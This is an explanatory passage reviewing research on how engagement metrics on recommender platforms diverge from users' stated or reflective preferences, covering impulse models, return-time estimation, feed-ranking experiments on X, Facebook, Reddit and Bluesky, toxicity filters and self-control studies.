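In the last row, the platform has instead found clips that hold the viewer's genuine interest for longer. Sessions last 14 items on average, the same as when p is 0.8 and q is 0.9. An engineer who started from the first row would see session length rise by 40 per cent in both cases, although the viewer gained 4 in one and lost 4 in the other.

Looking at the full distribution of session lengths, rather than just the average, would separate those two cases if the model were exactly right. It wouldn't separate every pair of cases, because p and q affect session length in the same way. For example, if clips are worth 3, a feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 gives the viewer a utility of 16 and one with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 gives a utility of 1, but both produce the same distribution of session lengths.

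### When longer sessions are good news

Even when impulse plays no part, longer sessions mean happier users only if the value per item doesn't fall too far. With p at zero, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 while v drops from 2 to 1.3 doubles the session to 20 items but cuts utility from 10 to 6. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They prove that whenever the most engaging content a platform could offer isn't the best for users, that content must either be more moreish than the best content or hold interest for longer with less value per item.

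*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) also finds a gap between engagement and utility, but in a model where users have no impulsive self and always choose the best option available to them. The platform has to decide whether to show them popular items or niche ones, without yet knowing how much they would value the niche ones.

Conversely, maximising engagement works well if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues give an upper limit on the user's loss. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1, the value per item is always within 0.05 of 2, and the user would watch 10 items of the feed that is best for them. The most engaging feed then leaves them worse off by at most about 1.2. If p can be as high as 0.8, the limit rises to 9.2, almost everything the user stood to gain in our example.

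Moreish content can also be good for people, since gripping programmes are often better ones. Suppose v = 2 + 0.4p, so that v rises with p, and q is 0.9. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, utility and session length both rise from 10 to 11. Beyond that point utility falls while sessions keep getting longer, until they peak at nearly 24 items, when p is about 0.93 and utility has fallen to zero. A platform that started with dull content would be right to follow engagement for a while, but its engineers couldn't tell from session length when to stop.

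Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, add that recommendations also need some immediate appeal because people can always do something else. One of the three once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched, then finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

In their model, each option has an "enrichment" value and a "temptation" value, and people choose by a weighted average of the two. Say our viewer gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6.

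| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Nature series | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the viewer scrolls elsewhere instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the nature series, they watch it and get 6. But a student who would otherwise be revising for an exam may be best off with no recommendation. Anwar and colleagues model which item people choose, while Kleinberg and colleagues model how long they stay. In both models, the right recommendation depends on what the person would otherwise be doing, which a viewing log doesn't record.

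### What else a platform could measure

Kleinberg and colleagues propose several kinds of data, including surveys, that could help a platform distinguish impulsive viewing from viewing that people value. Far fewer users answer surveys than leave a viewing record, so the researchers suggest using the answers to check whether engagement is a good guide to what users want, and relying on engagement where it is. If changes that lengthen sessions also tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should give engagement less weight.

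That check has to compare different versions of the feed, because comparing long and short sessions on the same feed can mislead. In the example with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the viewer's average utility is about 3 for sessions of 10 items and about 16 for sessions of 30, because a very long session is more likely to have come from lasting interest than from a run of impulse. Satisfaction would rise with session length even though impulse lowers this viewer's utility by an average of 4 per visit.

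A survey could also ask people how long they want to spend. If our viewer says 10 items but watches 14, the extra 4 equal p/(1−p), so p is 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising this regretted use, since it is zero when nobody visits. Impulse may also affect survey answers. Anwar and colleagues allow temptation to influence ratings, and assume only that people give enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing.

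Another proposal is to count how many people visit as well as how long they stay. Suppose half of a platform's users have an outside value of 1 and the other half have 1.5, perhaps because they have more to do in the evening. With clips worth 2, q = 0.9 and p = 0, everybody visits and watches 10 items. If p rises to 0.8, the busier half would get a utility of −1 from visiting, so they quit, while the others stay for 14 items. The average session grows by 40 per cent, but average viewing across all the original users falls from 10 items to 7.

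Changes to an app's design can also help show whether its content is moreish. In the model, a reminder to take a break is an item with no value and no pull, which leaves the user's interest intact. If one item in ten is a break, our most hooked viewer, with p at 10/11, goes from 20 items to about 16, and their utility rises from 0 to 4.4. For a viewer with p at zero, the same breaks only lower utility, from 10 to 8.9. So the content is probably moreish if many people leave right after a reminder, or if more people switch reminders on as the platform optimises for engagement.

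The number of thumbnails on the screen matters for a similar reason. Each one adds an option the user might choose on reflection, but also another chance of an impulsive click. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of triggering an impulsive click, five together have a 67 per cent chance. The number that maximises engagement will often be higher than the number that is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it is lower.

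Autoplay should have the opposite effect to a break, because it makes users less likely to stop and think. If a platform introduces autoplay and viewing grows much more for celebrity gossip than for science videos, Kleinberg and colleagues would conclude that the gossip is more moreish. They acknowledge that this inference relies on the designer's intuition about how autoplay affects people, which can't come from the data.

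*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports an experiment with 76 fairly heavy Netflix users in the United States in the summer of 2023. A randomly chosen half turned autoplay off for between 10 and 17 days. Compared with the other half, and with their own previous six months, they watched 21 fewer minutes a day, their sessions were 17 minutes shorter, and they left about 24 seconds more between videos.

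Having to press a button had a strikingly large effect, which fits the idea that autoplay raises p. But the shorter sessions don't show that the lost minutes were unwanted, since people may also stop because pressing the button is a bother. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having. The study also left out anyone who had previously turned autoplay off, and they may have minded it most.

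### Learning from when people come back

People may keep watching on impulse, but opening the app again the next day is more likely to be a decision. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea by assuming that a valuable session makes people more likely to return for a long time afterwards, while one that only tempts them to keep watching does so only in the short term.

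They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate at which someone opens the app is a constant base rate plus a contribution from every past session:

a₁b₁ exp(−b₁t) + a₂b₂ exp(−b₂t).

Here t is the time since that session. The first term is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of value. Each a is the expected number of extra visits that the session directly triggers through that effect, and each b is how quickly the effect fades. The model assumes that b₁ is larger than b₂, so the effect of impulse fades faster.

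With b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, as in their simulations, and time measured in days, a moreish session might have a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a valuable one a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Each triggers half an extra visit on average, but at different times.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day, moreish session | Extra visits per day, valuable session |
|---|---|---|
| Just after | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
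| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The size of each effect depends on what the person watched. The method compares return times after many different sessions to estimate which content has pull for that person and which has value. The platform can then recommend the valuable content.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, only one set of estimates fits, provided that the two effects fade at different speeds, the sessions vary enough in content, and what someone sees on a visit doesn't depend on when they visited before. The last condition is hard to meet in practice because most recommender systems update their suggestions in response to each visit.

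Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data simulated from their own model. It recovered the true values when the effects of pull and value faded at clearly different speeds, but couldn't separate the two when the speeds were equal. Recommending by estimated value gave the simulated user the highest utility possible, while recommending by pull and value combined gave little more than half of that, even when the two were only slightly opposed. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce as many, so a platform would have to pool data from similar people, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest as an option.

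### Other reasons to return

Even with unlimited data, the proof only separates an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. The researchers assume the slow one is value, so anything else that brings people back over the long term will look like value too.

Turner and colleagues' work on Twitter suggests that habit affects how often people post. If someone's habit of opening an app at breakfast grows stronger with use and outlasts their enjoyment, the method could overestimate how much they still value the content. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, in which a person's visits may have little to do with their experience on the platform.

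People also return because they have no good alternative. A parent whose child's school posts its notices in only one app will open it for years, even if they dislike the rest of the feed. If these visits are equally likely whatever the parent saw last time, a model can include them in its base rate. They are more of a problem when certain content prompts them, such as a thread about a school trip that the parent has to check all week.

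Sometimes the platform prompts the visit. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalyses an experiment in which Netflix sent push notifications, such as reminders of a new release, to about 2,000 members over roughly a week. The notifications strongly increased engagement. An analyst who didn't know which visits followed a notification could attribute the timing of those visits to the members' interest rather than to the company's messages.

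Revealed-preference models can also underestimate how much people value what they watch. Someone who watches one video, fixes their dripping tap and has no reason to come back for a year got what they wanted.

Agarwal and colleagues accept that people may keep returning to an app that doesn't serve their long-term goals. They still expect return times to be a better guide than engagement on average, and cite studies in which retention and utility were correlated. That is plausible, but it supports using return times only as one signal among several. They also warn that a platform could raise its daily user count with content whose short-lived appeal is strong enough to keep bringing people back. This weakens Kleinberg and colleagues' suggestion of counting active users, which works best when people who have a bad experience stay away.

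Platforms do use retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, approximates long-term value by looking for short-term behaviour that predicts it. People who open an image for less than a second seldom go on to save anything and often leave the app straight away, so the system treats such brief views as a bad sign. It rewards recommendations that lead to a series of further actions or to new uses of the service. These signals are more discriminating than session length, but if Pinterest chooses them because they predict that people will return, they will reflect habit and lack of alternatives as well as value.

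### Similar clips in a row

The formulas for session length and utility depend on each item being drawn independently from the same stock, so that p is the same at every step. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when a session is short compared with the amount of suitable content, since the feed won't run out of good items. But the formulas don't account for the possibility that one clip changes the effect of the next.

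*WatchLens* (2026), a research platform for video experiments, provides some evidence that this happens. People browsed 1,000 popular short videos, and the researchers varied only how the system picked what to offer next. When it offered similar videos, people watched for longer and left less often after a single video. A video's pull therefore seems to depend partly on what came before it.

Interest can also wear off gradually. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), it declines the longer people use a service, so even good recommendations can't raise engagement for ever. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a similar case in an appendix, where each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The user then chooses a stopping point, though impulse may carry them past it. As p rises, sessions get longer, then shorten abruptly each time the user decides to stop one item earlier. The broad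 conclusions still hold, but the warning sign is different, because engagement can drop several times before the user quits.

### Foreseeing one's own impulses

Users in the model know, at least on average, what a visit will do for them. Without that foresight nobody would go cold turkey. If p rises to 0.95 in our example, the expected session is 29 items and the expected utility is −9. A viewer who foresees this stays away. One who thinks "just a few clips" each evening keeps coming back, and the platform records its longest sessions yet with no fall in the number of users. (Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments that document self-control problems with social media.)

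*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide on reflection whether to accept a recommendation, but whose impulses determine how long they then stay. These users need a further kind of foresight, because they can teach the system what they want by turning down tempting items. For example, a person might want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs distract them. If the singer's music would hold them for 10 songs and calm music for 4, an engagement-maximising system with accurate estimates of both would gain from playing calm music only if they accept the singer less than 40 per cent of the time.

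Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, and that those who don't will end up with whatever suits the system. The required foresight can be considerable, but a signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click that only registers disapproval, can greatly reduce it. The same reasoning applies when an engineer wants a quick answer from a chatbot that earns more from long conversations.

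If people do behave like this, a refusal no longer reveals a simple preference. A music fan may skip a song they like more than the one they accept, to influence what plays tomorrow.

### Whose enjoyment counts

Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Their utility formula gives no value to anything the viewer watches after the reflective self has lost interest, even if it makes them laugh. Philosophers and economists dispute whether the reflective self's preferences should take priority, and this choice greatly affects the results.

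With p at 0.8 and q at 0.9, impulse adds 4 clips to the session and lowers utility from 10 to 6. If we count the pleasure of those clips as 1 each, utility returns to 10. If we count it as 2 each, utility is 14, the same as when the platform lengthened the session by holding the viewer's genuine interest.

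## How far use and clicks depart from what people say they want

The impulse model shows how people could spend time on things they don't value, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers can show users the posts that a platform picked for them and ask whether they want more posts like these.

### Tweets that users rated themselves

Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it saved the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, which emotions the author expressed and how it made them feel.

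The chronological tweets come from accounts that users chose to follow, so the comparison shows what the ranking adds to those choices. Overall, participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random engagement-ranked tweet would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 per cent of the time.

Participants rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, although they rated its tweets slightly higher overall. If one political tweet were drawn at random from each feed, the algorithm's would be rated higher about 45 per cent of the time. The algorithm's small overall advantage must therefore come from its non-political tweets or from a different mix of topics.

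The algorithm also picked angrier tweets. Participants rated the tweets' authors as angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and reported feeling angrier themselves, by 0.27. For political tweets, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings on whether users come back. Participants felt slightly happier reading the algorithm's tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

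Usage favours the algorithm more clearly than stated preferences do. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a seven-week experiment in 2023, in which switching users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement.

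The audit compares the tweets the algorithm picked with what users said about them. It can't show that people click on tweets they don't want, because the researchers didn't record what participants would have clicked. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. The chronological feed is also partly shaped by the algorithm, since people often follow accounts it has shown them.

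Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. Participants rated only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. Still, people who ask for a less hostile feed may mainly want fewer attacks on their own side.

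### What people actually and ideally want to read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested what happens when a system recommends what people would ideally like to read. They first asked 898 people to rate posts of news articles by how much they "actually" wanted to read each one and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained two models on these ratings, one to predict each kind of preference.

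In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts. The models used these reactions to predict which of ten further articles each person would most want to read, and the researchers randomly assigned people to the "actual" pick, the "ideal" pick or a random article. The ideal model was more likely than the actual model to recommend personal finance tips, for instance, and less likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

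Participants could choose to read the recommended article or let the researchers pick one of the ten at random. Everyone then read the recommended article regardless of their choice, so the later ratings also come from people who hadn't chosen it. The main results cover 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Apart from the first row, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale.

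| | Actual pick | Ideal pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the ideal pick also said they would pay about 19 per cent more per month for the service.

A company that looked only at clicks would choose the actual model, and people did enjoy that model's articles more. Their choices therefore revealed something about their tastes, but were a worse guide to which articles they felt had done them good.

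Both models, however, learned from what people said they wanted, even in the "actual" ratings. A system trained on clicks might have made recommendations different from either model's. Nearly half the people who got the "actual" model's pick chose a random article instead, so the model was far from perfect at predicting what would tempt them.

The ratings of benefit can also mislead, since people may say that financial tips left them better off just because such tips are supposed to. Khambatta and colleagues asked for ratings right after people read a single article, so they couldn't check whether anybody went on to save money or whether people would keep returning to a service they enjoyed less.

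### Curating a feed for someone else

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured both clicks and stated preferences in the same people, but on a small scale. They gave American adults aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and interact with whatever caught their attention. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a gap when someone engaged with a low-quality post, such as one from an unreliable source, but gave that type of content one coin or none.

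The researchers left out people without a gap because they wanted to interview people who had one about the reasons for it, so their final sample of 20 can't show how common such gaps are. During recruitment, 34 of the 38 people who got as far as this test had a gap, but the definition is broad. Someone who spread ten coins over eight posts as evenly as possible would give six of them one coin each, and would have a gap if they tapped on a low-quality post among those six.

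In the interviews, each of the 20 participants curated a feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They chose from 15 posts and explained their decisions. Their feeds favoured more trustworthy sources than a feed of the same posts ranked by engagement. They also resembled the engagement-ranked feed less than random selections did.

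The feeds curated by Kim and colleagues' participants contained about as wide a political mix as the engagement-ranked feed, unlike those that Milli and colleagues built from users' ratings. But the tasks were quite different, because Twitter users rated tweets by what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues' participants decided what a stranger ought to see. Kim and colleagues chose this task partly so that participants wouldn't feel they had to make their own tastes look respectable, but it also makes the curated feeds weak evidence of what participants wanted for themselves.

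The participants' explanations suggest one way a gap can grow between what people do and what they say they want. One participant liked a conspiracy theory post and then received many similar ones. A single like may show curiosity about that post without showing a wish to see more like it.

### Limits that people set on themselves

Ratings of single posts don't show whether people want to spend as much time on social media as they do. A student might give their phone to a flatmate before an exam, then ask for it back an hour later. Both actions are choices, and experiments on self-control use the earlier one as evidence about the later one.

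*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes an experiment with two interventions. About 2,000 American adults took part in 2020, according to a Brookings policy brief on the research, also titled *Digital addiction*. One intervention let people set limits on their future screen time, and the other temporarily paid them to use social media less.

People who expect to use their phones as much as they would like don't need a limit. If they set one and it cuts their use, then when they set it they didn't want some of the use it prevented. Allcott and colleagues found that the limits reduced use substantially. Setting a limit and using the phone are both revealed preferences, so the evidence doesn't depend on asking people whether they regret the time they spend on their phones.

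People cut their social media use by 56 minutes a day when they could earn $2.50 for each hour they gave up, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) note in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. If so, a person's use this month depends partly on their use last month.

To work out from these results what share of social media use is caused by self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues had to estimate how long people would spend on it without those problems. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the first minute of scrolling is worth 100 to someone and each further minute is worth 1 less than the last. When they plan their evening, they want to stop after 100 minutes, when another minute would be worth nothing. In the moment, temptation makes every minute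 feel worth 45 more, so they carry on for 145 minutes. Temptation then accounts for 45 of the 145 minutes, or 31 per cent.

The working-paper version of *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) attributes the same share of social media use to self-control problems. The payments also help express temptation in money. If $2.50 an hour removes 56 minutes of use and the response is proportional, a temptation that adds 45 minutes is about as strong as a payment of $2 an hour.

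The 31 per cent figure is a model estimate. It depends on separating temptation from habit and on assuming that people's plans are a better guide to what they want than what they do in the moment. Allcott and colleagues also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Someone who expects to scroll for 110 minutes but scrolls for 145 may set too loose a limit, or none, so the limits people choose can understate the problem.

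The estimate also implies that people would still use social media about two thirds as much if they had no self-control problems. This suggests that they want much of the time they spend on it, but not all.

### Apps that users wish did not exist

Someone can have perfect self-control and still use an app they would like to see disappear. In a 2025 study, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that many social media users are in this position, because being off a platform that everyone else uses is worse for them than being on it.

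The method compares how much people would have to be paid to leave a platform on their own with how much they would accept, or even pay, if everyone around them left too. Suppose a student would need $50 to give up an app for a month while their friends stayed on it, but would pay $10 for the whole group to give it up. With the present situation as zero, the app's value to the student is as follows.

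| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app | $0 |
| Everyone except the student uses it | −$50 |
| Nobody uses it | +$10 |

On any given evening, the student can choose only between the first two rows, and they open the app. That choice reveals that they would rather be on it than be the only one missing, but nothing about the third row, which was never an option.

In the self-control experiment, people's earlier choices conflicted with their later ones. This student, by contrast, may never regret opening the app, and a personal time limit would only make them miss what their friends were talking about. An analyst couldn't use a usage log to distinguish this student from someone who loves the app. To tell them apart, the analyst has to offer people a choice about what the whole group does.

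Such a choice is harder to judge well, because few people have experienced a month in which everyone they know left an app at once. They may overestimate how much they would enjoy it, or forget that the group might move to another app with the same problems. The $50 figure is easier to trust, since people know what it is like to miss a conversation.

### Five alternative feeds over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative social media feeds for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. The study used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, randomly assigning each person to the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives.

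Two of the alternatives moved up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved down posts with insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, the other with posts that a language model predicted both parties would find valuable. The last added news from 95 reliable outlets.

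In the paper's overall results, people spent 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds) more per day on X, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit. These changes are less trivial than they sound, because participants spent only about three minutes a day on X on their computers. But the overall figures are almost identical to those for the two bridging feeds alone, and a simple average of all five feeds gives an increase on X of just 0.13 minutes, so it is safer to look at each feed separately.

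| Change to the feed | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day | Reported experiences, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging posts up | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.025 |
| Bridging posts up, toxic posts down | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 | −0.016 |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 | −0.064 |
| Posts that both parties might value | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 | −0.010 |
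| Added news | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.068 |

(Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.)

If the time people spend on a platform shows what they want, X users preferred four of the five alternative rankings to X's own, while Facebook users mostly preferred the original. Stray and colleagues note that researchers often assume platforms have tuned their rankings to maximise time spent, in which case changing a feed should reduce it. Most of the Facebook results fit that assumption. The X results suggest that X's engineers had not found the ranking that kept people on the platform longest, at least on a computer.

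The last column combines participants' answers to four questions about the previous two weeks: whether they had experienced a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had an experience that affected them negatively, and seen content they considered bad for the world. Across all five feeds, the combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, which Stray and colleagues describe as an increase in reports of negative experiences. The news and stereotype feeds account for most of the fall. But a separate questionnaire about how cheerful, calm and active people felt showed no change in well-being.

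People asked to design a feed tend to include reliable news, so the decline with added news is a problem for anyone who takes stated preferences at face value. People may like the idea of news more than the news itself. But accurate reporting on a war or a disaster could also lead someone to say they had seen something bad for the world, even if they were glad to know about it. Answers to the question can't show which explanation is right.

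The random assignment makes it fairly clear that the changes to the feeds caused these differences. It doesn't show which individual posts people wanted. Nor does the combined score show whether the people who spent longer on X were the ones who had worse experiences, because it mixes answers about all three platforms. The extension also had no effect on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey. (The researchers found no sign that people in some groups dropped out more than others.)

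### What happens when toxic posts disappear

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues made a simpler change. In 2022, they recruited 742 people and, for a random group of them, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Their browser extension predicted what share of readers would call a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and hid the text if that share was above 30 per cent. It removed about 7 per cent of what the group would otherwise have seen and closed the gaps, so nothing on the page showed that a post was missing.

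As a result, people spent 9 per cent less time on Facebook and 7 per cent less on YouTube. The change on Twitter was too small to distinguish from chance. People also opened 24 per cent fewer comment sections on Facebook and 13 per cent fewer on Twitter, but likes and posts didn't fall consistently, so a platform that counted only likes would have missed most of the change. Perhaps people will read an argument in private that they wouldn't publicly endorse.

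The participants shifted part of the lost time to other social media sites that the extension didn't filter, where they spent 1.8 minutes more per day. They may have wanted the toxic posts and gone looking for them, or they may have found the filtered feeds thinner or duller for some other reason.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 4,120 people, to separate curiosity from enjoyment. Participants copied out a short post, either toxic or a milder version of the same sentence, and could click to see three comments on it. Clicking earned them nothing. Those given the toxic version were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click; the average click rate was 34 per cent.

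The participants then named the lowest payment they would accept to copy out 100 posts. The person who asked for the least would get the job and receive the second-lowest amount anyone had asked for, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. If people like toxic posts, they should accept less money to read more of them. There was only suggestive evidence that participants asked for more after a racist post than after its harmless counterpart. They asked for about the same after a post with a swear word as after a politer insult. They also rated the racist post as less entertaining than its counterpart, and the post with the swear word as more entertaining than the politer insult.

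People clicked more on toxic posts in general, but seemed to dislike reading only one of the two kinds. Judged by clicks alone, both kinds would look equally attractive. This design again uses one choice to help interpret another, here the payment people ask for to help interpret their clicks. But it involved very few posts, and copying out text for money is very different from scrolling through a feed. In the abstract of a May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues no longer mention welfare and say only that toxic content triggers curiosity and increases engagement.

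### Why the results for X differ

The studies disagree about whether reducing hostility in feeds makes people spend less time on X. In the six-month experiment, moving bridging posts up and toxic posts down increased time on X by 0.48 minutes a day. Hiding toxic posts in 2022 had no clear effect on time spent on X. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), changed how prominently hostile political posts appeared on X for ten days. According to The Decoder, people whose feeds showed these posts less prominently spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

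The length of the experiments may explain part of this. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a ten-day experiment might end while people still miss the arguments and haven't found something else to read. The experiments also tested different changes. Hiding posts only removes material, while moving constructive posts up gives people something in its place. X also changed a great deal between 2022 and 2024.

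The experiments don't test these explanations separately, but they do give reason to doubt that people have a fixed appetite for hostile posts that a platform could infer from their clicks. How long people stay seems to depend on what else the feed offers.

### A cleaner feed and worse mental health

In surveys, people tend to say they want less hostility online. Milli and colleagues cite one in which American adults said that social media platforms amplify hostile and emotional posts but shouldn't. One might expect users to feel better if they saw fewer hostile posts without having to change their habits.

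For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid toxic posts from some of 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. They asked everyone about symptoms of anxiety and depression before and after. In the group with cleaner feeds, symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations (with a margin of error of about ±0.10), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

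The extension hid a similar number of harmless posts at random for another group. Their symptoms didn't rise, so the harm doesn't seem to come simply from having fewer posts to read. The effect was similar during the election campaign and outside it, and it was still there six weeks after the first follow-up survey.

The researchers think the explanation is mostly social. People with filtered feeds felt 0.34 standard deviations lonelier. The effect on symptoms was larger for those who normally saw more posts from ordinary people than from celebrities and organisations, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit. An angry post from a cousin may be unpleasant, but you also learn from it what your cousin is worried about. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the participant's own side, so the filter often hid rude posts by allies about opponents.

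Together with the fall in Facebook use in 2022, this result gives some support to revealed preference. People spent less time on a feed without toxic posts, and that feed may also have been worse for them. A survey asking whether they wanted less hostility would have favoured the filtered feed. Participants with filtered feeds were also no more likely than others to report a change in their experience of social media, so asking them to rate the new feed might not have revealed any harm either.

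The same paper cites experiments in which people gave up Facebook altogether before American elections. Their well-being improved slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations in 2018 and about 0.06 in 2020, so more time on a platform does not necessarily mean greater welfare. A person could be better off without the platform, yet worse off on a version that hides what their friends are angry about.

The six-month study also casts some doubt on how widely the finding applies. When Stray and colleagues moved toxic posts down the feed instead of hiding them, well-being didn't change, and the estimate was precise enough to make a change of 0.15 standard deviations unlikely. The two studies used different questionnaires, one about good spirits and the other about symptoms. People can also still reach a post that has been moved down if they keep scrolling, which may be enough to keep them in touch with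 what their friends are saying.

### Turning down the most extreme users

A different approach is to reduce the influence of the few people who post most of the toxic material. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

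Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* summarises a comparison of three social feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less weight to people who post a lot and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed.

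After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Yet the engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. An analyst who looked only at those actions might have concluded that users didn't mind which feed they got.

The researchers controlled the whole ranking, which outsiders can't do on most platforms, so they could compare complete feeds and not just adjustments to an existing one. The results may not carry over to larger platforms, because Bluesky's users lean left and eight weeks gives people little time to change their habits. Enjoyment is also narrower than mental health, since people can like a feed more while feeling lonelier.

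If both findings hold, they may differ because of whose posts disappear. Hiding toxic posts did the most harm to people whose feeds came largely from their peers. Showing less from a few prolific accounts may remove much of the same hostility while keeping most of what friends and relatives write.

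## Which preferences count when words and actions conflict

In the news experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people were more willing to read what they "actually" wanted but felt better off after reading what they "ideally" wanted. Which articles to recommend depends on what a preference is and on which preferences should count when a person's preferences conflict, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle those questions.

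### A pattern in choices or a state of mind

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in their 2008 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argue that economics is about choices and doesn't need to explain what happens in people's heads. On this view, saying that our viewer prefers clips to documentaries means only that they choose clips when both are available. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, points out that this is a narrow claim about how economists use the word "prefer". An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean it in the ordinary sense.

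If so, the viewer who chooses clips and says they prefer documentaries isn't contradicting the economist, because the two use "prefer" in different senses. But a platform that gives people what they prefer in the economist's sense still has to explain why doing so is good.

In a 1973 lecture, the economist Amartya Sen criticised the narrow view, arguing that economists exaggerate how hard it is to learn about preferences through introspection and conversation, and underestimate how hard it is to learn about them from behaviour. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he added that people sometimes act out of commitment to what they think is right, even if it leaves them worse off. The economist Schipper replies to Gul and Pesendorfer that even standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

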